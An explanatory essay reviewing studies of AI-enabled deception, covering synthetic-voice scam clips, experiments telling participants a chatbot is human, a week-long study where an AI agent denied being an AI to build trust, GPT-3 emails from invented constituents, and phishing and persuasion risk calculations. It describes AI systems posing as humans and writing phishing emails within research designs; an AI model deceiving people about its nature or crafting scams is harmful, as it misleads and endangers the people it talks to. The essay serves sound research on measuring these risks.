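For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote the openings of four scam calls, including a false bank warning and a false lottery win. They made 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds with two male speakers and two commercial synthetic voices, in calm and urgent tones. The consent form stated that listeners would hear both AI and human voices. The 22 American listeners labeled each clip "AI", "human" or "unsure".

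Listeners were right 37.5% of the time. Bhatti and colleagues call this worse than chance, which they take as 50%, but they counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. Someone who picked among the three answers at random would score 33%. The published results for each clip imply that listeners chose "unsure" between 11% and 21% of the time. Their definite answers were right 42% to 47% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. On another of the researchers' measures, listeners were about as likely to call a human voice AI as to call an AI voice AI.

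The human recordings may have made the test harder than it would be in real life. The researchers wrote the "ums" and repetitions into the scripts, so the two men who recorded them had to read hesitations aloud. Listeners labelled five of the eight human clips as AI more often than as human, and some complained of a monotonous delivery. With only two speakers, these results may reflect how those men read rather than how human callers sound.

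This design deceives nobody and avoids US limits on calls that use artificial voices. It shows whether a voice contains clues that listeners can use to tell whether it is AI. It doesn't show who would lose money, because all 16 clips, human and AI, were scams. A listener could score full marks for recognising a human voice and still give the caller her card number. Another could mistake an AI voice for a human one and still hang up because she had never entered a lottery.

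### Detection scores when fakes are rare

Suppose that a listener spots 70% of fake voices, which is her hit rate, and wrongly doubts 30% of real ones, which is her false alarm rate. In a test where half the clips are fake, 70% of the clips she doubts really are fake. In ordinary life, suppose that one call in a hundred is fake. This is what happens over 10,000 calls:

| | Fake calls | Real calls | Total |
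|---|---|---|---|
| She doubts the voice | 70 | 2,970 | 3,040 |
| She believes the voice | 30 | 6,930 | 6,960 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 70 of the 3,040 calls she doubts are fake, or 2.3%. With a hit rate *h*, a false alarm rate *f* and a base rate *b* (the share of all calls that are fake), the share of doubted calls that are fake is

hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

Nobody could live like this for long, because she would be accusing three in ten genuine callers. She would learn to doubt a voice only when the evidence was strong. Signal detection theory separates that threshold from her ability to tell the voices apart, which it measures as

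d′ = z(h) − z(f),

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. For this listener, d′ = 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05. If she is willing to doubt only 1% of real callers, z(f) is −2.33, so z(h) is −2.33 + 1.05 = −1.28, and her hit rate falls to 10%. Her hearing is exactly as good as before, but she now misses 90% of the fakes instead of 30%.

A score from warned listeners doesn't give the rate at which AI fools unwarned people. Warned listeners have been told that fakes are common and to listen for them. The formula can't recover the true rate either, because people outside a test pay more attention to what the caller wants than to the voice. A strange request could make them suspicious of a voice that sounds perfect.

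### Telling people that an AI is human

Some researchers tell people that the AI is a person, to measure the effect of that belief. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited British and American adults with negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine. Claude Sonnet 4 argued with them about a conspiracy theory they believed, except in a control group, where it discussed the fire department. The researchers told one group that their partner was an AI. They told another that it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and made this believable with delays, spelling mistakes and office hours.

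Belief fell by 7 points on a 100-point scale with the AI label and by 13 with the human label. But the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the human-label group. They had no reason to remove such people from the AI-label group. If sceptical people are also harder to persuade, removing them accounts for part of the difference. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would reduce the average fall with the human label to about 9 points, and most of its advantage would disappear. An earlier study by Boissin and colleagues, which used a similar method on conspiracy theories in general, found no meaningful difference between the labels.

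The researchers limited the deception fairly well. Every participant had told the recruitment website that they were willing to join deceptive studies, a broad form of authorised deception. The researchers instructed the AI to admit that it was an AI if anyone asked. They also debriefed everyone and let them remove their data.

A false label is harder to defend when people are confiding something. Keung and So (2025), in *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, had 110 people in Hong Kong spend up to 50 minutes discussing a real worry with a counselling chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers randomly told each person that the counsellor was either a human or an AI. People who believed it was human rated the support 7.12 out of 10, compared with 6.34 in the other group. After those who had believed it was human learned the truth, their rating of the same conversation fell to 6.61.

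Keung and So conclude that concealing AI in counselling is unacceptable, because clients have a right to know whom they are confiding in. In their own study, they withheld this from 55 people until those people had filled in a questionnaire due within 12 hours. They excluded anyone with a diagnosed psychiatric disorder, and average stress didn't rise after the reveal. They could still have reduced the risk by asking people to discuss an invented worry, though the conversations would have been somewhat less realistic. Twenty people also dropped out, and researchers who reveal the truth at the end need a separate way to inform people who leave early.

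These two studies measure how people behave when they believe researchers who tell them a chatbot is human. They don't show how often a chatbot would pass as human if the researchers hadn't said so.

### A week of messages from a hidden AI

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends someone online for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, imitated the friendship stage. Their 22 volunteers agreed to a study of how people form relationships online, and spent a week exchanging WhatsApp messages with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The researchers told them both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that denied being an AI. The other was a university employee with six hours of training.

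On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of volunteers (ten people) and the human with 18% (four people). Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

The gap is less certain than it looks. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so the result partly compares the apps. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew, and those who stayed may have enjoyed the conversations more than those who left. The human partners were employees fitting the chats into their working day, so the AI may have done better partly because it was more attentive. Attentiveness is a real advantage of AI, but trafficked workers in scam compounds, who chat with targets all day under threat, might have done better than the employees.

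After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. But during the week, nearly everyone who had doubts had decided that the AI was human. One volunteer had asked it directly, believed its denial, and said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Gressel and colleagues attributed the high score to hindsight. The question had also become much easier, because volunteers now knew that exactly one of their two partners was an AI. Reporting only that score would have suggested that people are good at spotting AI.

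Installing a free app is also very different from handing over savings, and Gressel and colleagues don't present the 46% as a prediction of financial loss. Their interviews with 145 insiders from scam operations suggest why. The workers who build the friendship pass each victim to senior specialists, who persuade the victim to invest. An AI could be good at building friendships but bad at persuading people to invest. Researchers could test something slightly closer to financial loss by giving each volunteer $20 and having the partner ask to borrow it.

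The paper calls its deception authorised, but the consent form told people only that the researchers couldn't disclose everything in advance. The ethics board accepted that the study was no riskier than everyday online messaging, where people are often unsure who the other person is. The comparison is weak because few strangers online follow an agenda taken from scammers' playbooks. The study's precautions were much stronger than this argument. The team screened volunteers for distress, kept the conversations platonic, set up automatic alerts for worrying words, reviewed the chats twice a day, and debriefed people immediately with an offer to delete their data. It recorded no cases of distress, but one volunteer called the AI's company "almost addictive", and only a follow-up some weeks later could show whether losing the friend had upset people.

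### Letters from constituents who did not exist

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University ran an early experiment of this kind in 2020 and published it in 2023. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, they describe sending 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the rest based on the students' examples. The emails came from invented constituents and took left-wing or right-wing positions on six issues.

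Legislators answered the AI's emails only about 2 percentage points less often than the students'. The response rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy, but the AI's was about 4 points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some legislators noticed mistakes, such as an email in which a writer named Rebecca claimed to be a single father.

Kreps and Kriner treated a reply as a sign that the email seemed credible, assuming that a busy legislator wouldn't answer obvious nonsense. They could have tested this assumption by including some obviously robotic emails. If offices had answered those just as often, the similar reply rates to the human and AI emails would show only that the offices weren't reading closely. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so the experiment now matters mainly for its method and for the question of whether researchers may deceive officials in this way.

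### Whether public office weakens the claim to consent

Researchers who deceive politicians often argue that being tested is part of a politician's job. *Experiments on politicians, South Africa edition* (Blattman, 2011) discusses a study whose ethics committee advised against even debriefing the subjects, because they were officials doing their public duty. Researchers also usually argue that a fake letter takes up only a few minutes of an official's time.

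The argument about public duty works well when a study checks something that officials owe the public. Earlier researchers emailed legislators under Hispanic, Black or Muslim names to see whether the legislators answered some constituents less often. An official who discriminates is unlikely to volunteer for that test, and Times Higher Education's *Sending politicians fake emails is sometimes necessary* points out that American courts have recognised the value of such audits as evidence. Kreps and Kriner, however, were mainly testing GPT-3. They used legislators to see whether its emails could pass for a person's, and public office doesn't oblige anyone to help researchers with that. The argument also doesn't cover the staff who open the mail, because they aren't elected.

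The emails took little of each office's time but a lot in total. If reading each one took two minutes, the experiment used about 1,080 hours of legislators' and staff time, not counting replies. Many state legislators have other jobs and share a few staff. Erickson reports in *There probably needs to be a law* that Daniel Linville, a West Virginia legislator, complained that he couldn't get the researchers to answer his questions. Erickson wrongly says that AI generated all the letters, but an email from an invented constituent wastes the same amount of time whether a person or AI wrote it. Real constituents also lose if their letters wait longer or if legislators start to distrust their mail.

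Politicians don't seem to object to research practices any less than other people do. Naurin and Öhberg (2019), in *Ethics in Elite Experiments*, asked 1,864 Swedish politicians and 3,755 citizens to rate how problematic they found various practices, on a scale where 7 meant completely unproblematic. Politicians averaged 3.49 and citizens 3.70, so the politicians were slightly more concerned. The questions were about surveys, and fake letters might well bother politicians more.

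A team repeating the experiment today could avoid inventing constituents. It could recruit real ones, ask each what they want to tell their legislator, and randomly give them either an AI's draft or a person's draft to approve and sign. The legislator would still not know who had drafted the letter, but would be answering a real constituent about a real concern. Afterwards, the team could tell each office which letters were part of the study.

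## From study results to estimates of real-world risk

Most experiments measure one event between an AI's message and the harm people worry about, such as a reply from a legislator's office or a click on a test email. They don't measure whether a vote changes or a pension is stolen. To estimate the harm, a reader has to work out what else must happen, assign a probability to each step and multiply.

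### From an email to a loss

Suppose that criminals send 100,000 AI-written emails. With these illustrative figures, 54 people lose money:

| Step | Share that continues | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the inbox | 90% | 90,000 |
| The recipient opens it | 50% | 45,000 |
| The recipient clicks the link | 10% | 4,500 |
| The recipient types in a password | 60% | 2,700 |
| The criminals turn the password into money | 2% | 54 |

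If each victim loses $1,000 on average, the campaign takes $54,000. In symbols, the total loss is

N × d × o × c × p × m × L,

where N is the number of emails, d, o, c, p and m are the shares in the table from top to bottom, and L is the average loss.

Doubling any of these numbers doubles the total, so the most important step to measure is the one with the widest plausible range. If the click rate could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the estimate ranges from 27 to 108 victims. But phishing experiments don't measure the share of stolen passwords that lead to a loss. If that share could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%, the estimate ranges from 5 to 540 victims, and a bigger click study would barely narrow it.

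The average loss is just as hard to estimate. Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, cite two FBI figures. In one, 300,497 phishing victims reported losses of over $52 million, or about $173 each. In the other, 92,371 older victims of all kinds of fraud lost $1.7 billion in 2021, or about $18,400 each. These averages differ by a factor of about 100, and neither is clearly the right one, because phishing may be only the first step in a fraud that the FBI counts under another heading.

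Independent errors in the inputs to an estimate partly cancel. Suppose the click rate, the share of passwords that lead to a loss and the average loss could each be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. The estimated total loss is then uncertain by a factor of about 3^√3, or 6.7. If all three inputs are wrong by a factor of 3 in the direction that raises the total, or all three in the direction that lowers it, the total is wrong by a factor of 27.

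Most studies report clicks per email delivered. That rate already accounts for people who never opened the email, so multiplying it by the open rate would count opening twice. The 10% in the table is the share of people who clicked after opening the email, which corresponds to a click rate of 5% per email delivered in a typical study.

Combining a click rate from one study with a password rate from another is also risky, because the steps affect each other. Baillon and colleagues measured both at the Dutch ministry. About a third of the unwarned employees clicked, and 68% of those gave a password, which produces the overall rate of 22%. Men were more likely than women to click, but there was some evidence that men who clicked were less likely than women who clicked to enter a password. Overall, men and women gave away passwords about equally often, so measuring only clicks would have wrongly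 suggested that men were at greater risk.

AI can also increase the number of emails sent, which a click rate doesn't measure. In Czybik and colleagues' study, the human expert needed 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 tailored emails, which drew 24 clicks, or about two per hour of work. The AI produced about 79 emails an hour on one graphics processor, which at its 10% click rate is about eight clicks an hour. The AI's emails therefore posed a greater risk to the university as a whole, even though each recipient was more likely to click on an email written by the human.

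### From a conversation to a changed mind

For persuasion, the steps are reach, attention, effect and persistence. Suppose that a campaign shows an advert to 10 million people and 1% of them start talking to its chatbot. The chatbot raises support for a policy by 10 percentage points among those people, and 40% of that effect lasts until election day. The campaign has gained

10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 4,000 supporters.

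If 0.1% of people talk to the chatbot, the gain is 400 supporters, and if 10% do, it is 40,000. The calculation works only when the effect is measured as a change in the share of people who support something, not as a change in the average rating on a 0–100 slider.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured several of these steps. In a survey experiment with 5,198 people, a chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper college tuition by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of the increase remained five weeks later.

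The team then bought adverts on Meta that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the same advert to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 new supporters. Those supporters would be 0.04% of the people reached, about a three-hundredth of the 13 points in the survey.

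Even this estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the chatbot works as well on people who click an advert as on survey volunteers. Chen and colleagues found their survey volunteers more willing to engage. For the video, they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a survey effect would remain in real advertising. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%. If 14% also applied to the chatbot, the 57,000 would fall to about 8,000.

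Which method looks cheaper also depends on that number. Chen and colleagues estimated that the chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per person persuaded, against $100 for video adverts. To reach the $100, they used the lowest expert answer, 1%, but they did not reduce the chatbot's effect. With the median answer, the adverts would cost about $7 per person. If the chatbot's effect shrank by the same proportion, the chatbot would cost roughly $340 to $530.

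Chen and colleagues were open about both assumptions. Both favour the chatbot, so their conclusion that chatbots were not yet a much greater threat than ordinary campaigning still holds if either is changed. Quoting only "$48 against $100" will give the opposite impression.

How much of an effect persists also depends on how it is measured. A little under 40% of the chatbot's effect on the yes-or-no question about tuition remained after five weeks. Among the same people over the same period, its effect on an average of three five-point questions about immigration fell from 0.363 to 0.206, so 57% remained.

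### Do laboratory tests predict what people do?

A few studies have tested the same people in the laboratory and in the field, which can help show whether a laboratory result can substitute for a missing field measurement.

Oliveira, Rocha and colleagues (2017), in *Age-Related Vulnerabilities to Social-Engineering Attacks*, sent daily phishing emails to 100 younger and 58 older adults for 21 days. More than 40% of participants clicked at least once. On the last day, participants rated how likely they were to click on similar emails, from 1 to 5. Older people averaged 1.96 and younger people 2.30, so the older group thought itself safer, but older women were the most susceptible. An organisation that used the ratings to decide whom to protect would have focused on the wrong group.

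Asking people to judge emails works somewhat better than asking them to predict their own behaviour. Pehlivanoglu's team sent 182 adults aged 18 to 90 two imitation phishing emails a day for 30 days, without telling them about it. Each person then came to a laboratory and rated 40 emails, half of them phishing, from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". The team used signal detection theory to measure how well people told the two kinds apart.

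People who did worse in the laboratory were more likely to fall for the emails at home, but the correlation was only −0.21. Laboratory scores explained about 4% of the variation in susceptibility at home. If both scores followed a normal curve, someone with a below-average laboratory score would have a 57% chance of being more susceptible than average at home, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

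The link may look weaker than it is partly because the home score was crude. It ran from 0 to 3, with a point each for opening, clicking and submitting information at least once in 60 emails. A careful person who opened one email out of curiosity got a point, while someone whose spam folder caught everything got 0, however careless they were.

Older people did worse on both tests. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues call the laboratory test ecologically valid, meaning true to everyday life. That is reasonable for comparing age groups, but the correlation between the two tests is much too weak to support their suggestion that clinics could use the laboratory test to diagnose individuals. Field experiments have consistently found that susceptibility rises with age, but studies using other laboratory tasks have found the opposite. The team cites one in which older people were better at telling phishing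 emails from genuine ones, and another in which younger people gave away more information on fake websites.

Persuasion research has a similar problem with ratings. Chen and colleagues note that how persuasive a message seems rarely correlates with how much it changes minds, and they criticise OpenAI for basing a risk rating on judgements of how persuasive messages seem.

Reithmaier, Thiel and colleagues (2025), in *Vision*, blame much of the gap in phishing research on tasks in which people judge pictures of emails with nothing else to do. They built a simulated inbox in which people sort mail against a timer while the software records what they open, hover over and click. This inbox looks like an improvement, but the published test measured only whether five researchers found the software easy to use. It is still unknown whether clicks in the simulated inbox predict clicks in a real one.

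### How much a warning matters

At the Dutch ministry, 22% of employees who had received no warning gave away their passwords, compared with 16% of those who had received three emails of advice and 14% of those who had received an imitation phishing email 40 days earlier. The advice therefore cut the rate by 27%, and the imitation email cut it by 36%.

Advice worked mainly by reducing clicks. The earlier imitation email also reduced clicks, and it lowered the share of clickers who then typed in a password from 68% to 58%.

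These figures can be used to adjust the German result, in which a warned workforce clicked on 10% of the AI's tailored emails. At the ministry, advice cut clicks from about 33% to 26%. If the German warning had the same proportional effect, the click rate without it would have been about 13%. If it cut the rate by the same number of percentage points, the rate would have been 17%. No evidence favors either assumption, so an estimate should give both rates.

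### Why effects shrink outside the journals

A study differs from real life if it includes a warning, a forced conversation or an artificial task. A collection of studies can also mislead, even if every study in it was well run, because journals don't publish a random sample of results. The best evidence for this comes from outside AI, in research on "nudges", small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reworded reminder letter.

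In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with all 126 trials that two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States had run on government programmes, which covered 23 million people. On average, nudges raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

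DellaVigna and Linos estimate that about 70% of the gap between nudges' effects in published studies and in practice comes from selective publication, made worse by small samples, rather than from nudges working less well in the real world. Differences in the nudges themselves, such as their subject and how they tried to influence people, account for most of the rest.

When samples are small, which results look impressive depends largely on luck. Suppose that a nudge truly raises take-up by 2 points and that many teams test it in small trials with a standard error of 3 points. A result is statistically significant at the usual threshold only if the estimated effect is at least 5.9 points, which happens in about one trial in ten. If journals publish only those trials, the published average is about 7.3 points, more than three times the true effect. With large trials and a standard error of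 0.5 points, nearly all the results would be significant and the published average would be almost exactly right.

A striking result from a small phishing study warrants caution. In a comparison of two groups of 25 people, only a gap of roughly 25 points or more can reach significance, so any significant gap will look large. The 54% click rate for tailored AI emails comes from a group of about that size. It may be right, but a repeat of the study would be more likely to find a smaller gap over ordinary spam than a larger one. This concern applies much less to persuasion experiments with tens of thousands of people. Their estimates should be lowered for a different reason, which is that participants were made to pay attention to the messages.

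The nudge units' effect was 16% of the one in journals, Chen's experts guessed that 14% of a video's effect would survive, and eight weeks of hidden chatbot persuasion had about 9% of the effect of a single open conversation. These ratios have different causes, so they don't show that real effects are generally about a seventh of those reported in studies. The nudge figure mostly reflects what journals publish, the experts' figure is a guess about inattentive viewers, and the chatbot's figure reflects how rarely it raised the subject. A large, preregistered study of people in their ordinary inboxes may need no discount.

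DellaVigna and Linos could make the nudge comparison only because they had the results of every trial, including the disappointing ones. Companies that sell phishing tests hold similar archives. If one of them released its results for every AI-written email it had tested, without names, researchers could check whether the published click rates are typical. People with experience of running trials at scale could also help by predicting results. When DellaVigna and Linos asked forecasters to predict the nudge units' results, most guessed too high, but people who worked on nudges for a living were almost exactly right.

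### Which way a study errs

| Feature of the study | Likely error | What it can do to the result |
|---|---|---|
| People must read the message or talk to the AI | Too high | Fewer than 1% of Chen's advert viewers had a real conversation |
| The emails bypass the spam filter | Too high | Little at the German university, where the filter flagged 1 of 3,949 when tested |
| The stakes are invented | Usually too high | People follow bad advice more readily when mistakes cost them nothing |
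| Volunteers expect some kind of test | Too low | Preparation cut stolen passwords by 27% to 36% at the Dutch ministry |
| Each person gets one message | Too low | A click rate of 2.5% per email becomes 41% after 21 emails |
| The AI model is out of date | Usually too low | Unknown until someone tests a newer model |

The figure for repeated messages assumes that everyone is equally likely to click each time, so the chance of at least one click is 1 − 0.975²¹. This is close to what Oliveira and colleagues observed over their 21 days. A click rate of only 2.5% in a one-message study can therefore mean that about two in five people click at least once over three weeks.

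A study usually has features from both halves of the table, as the test on older volunteers did. Errors in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel out, so a team should estimate each one separately, with a range, as in the adjustment for the German warning.

Calling a result a "lower bound" requires more than one reason to think it is too low. Czybik and colleagues had several, including the warning and the small AI models, and the only factor that could have made the result too high, the bypassed filter, made little difference. Their upper bound is much less well supported. They treated the human expert's 24% click rate as a limit on what more advanced AI could achieve, but that expert had only seven minutes per email. An AI could beat someone working at that speed, and AI has since been more persuasive than professional persuaders in conversation.

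### Reading results from older models

Published figures about AI are often out of date by the time most people read them. Czybik's team used AI models from 2024 and early 2025 and was due to present the work in August 2026, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work.

An old result is still useful for the steps that depend mainly on people. A better AI model won't change how many colleagues report a suspicious email, and it probably won't much change how quickly opinions drift back after a conversation. In a phishing test of more than 50,000 Walmart employees, described in *Phish Out of Water*, Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues found that 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported the email, and reporting will matter just as much when the emails are better written.

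Estimates for the steps that depend on writing quality go out of date quickly. A 2024 finding that AI matched human experts is weak evidence of how they compare now, and a finding that AI did worse than a human is even weaker. A finding that AI could do something stays valid longer, because newer models can usually do it too. But a real attack could still become less successful if spam filters improve, people grow suspicious or AI companies block such requests.

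Comparing an old study with a new one doesn't show how much of a change is due to the model, because the people and emails differ too. A new study can solve this by including the old model. Suppose a 2024 model got a 10% click rate in 2024. In 2026, a team randomly assigns people to get emails from either that model or a current one, and the click rates are 6% and 12%. People have become harder to fool with the old model's emails, and the current model is twice as effective as the old one. Without the old model, the team would have seen only a rise from 10% to 12% and concluded that little had changed.

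Teams can rerun a study with its original model more easily if the model's weights are available to download, because nobody can withdraw or quietly update a downloaded copy. If the study used a commercial service, they depend on the company keeping the old version available.

### What a report has to state

A reader can adjust for most of these problems, but only if the report includes the necessary details.

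| Detail | Example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Chen and colleagues name the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Two models with the same name can behave differently |
| Dates of the experiment | Their first survey ran on 19–24 December 2024, with a follow-up on 22–27 January 2025 | The publication date can be a year or more later |
| What participants were told | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues quote their description of the study and list what they left out | Readers can judge how suspicious people were |
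| Exclusions | Baillon and colleagues tested 10,929 of the ministry's 12,567 employees and explain why they left out the rest | Removing certain people can create or hide an effect |
| Group sizes and dropouts | 3,412 of Chen's 5,198 participants answered the follow-up | Readers can calculate the uncertainty and test the worst case |

Reports of phishing studies should also give the number of emails sent, delivered, opened and clicked, and of passwords entered, so that readers can estimate several steps of the calculation from the same group of people. They should state whether the emails bypassed a filter and how many each person received. Reports of persuasion studies should give the number of people who had the chance to talk to the AI and the number who did.

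Here is a usable summary of an imaginary study:

> In March 2026 we sent 1,000 employees one email each, written by [model and version]. We had told them that within six months we would test their response to unusual messages. We excluded 40 people on leave before assigning groups. The spam filter was off. Of 500 tailored emails, 490 arrived; 50 people clicked and 30 entered a password. Of 500 generic emails, 485 arrived; 20 people clicked and 11 entered a password. We did not measure financial loss.

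Stating what a study's results can't be used to estimate matters as much as reporting the numbers. A newspaper can still ignore that statement, but it can't claim that the researchers left it out. Francia and colleagues set a good example by saying plainly that their ratings can't be used to estimate how often real phishing succeeds.
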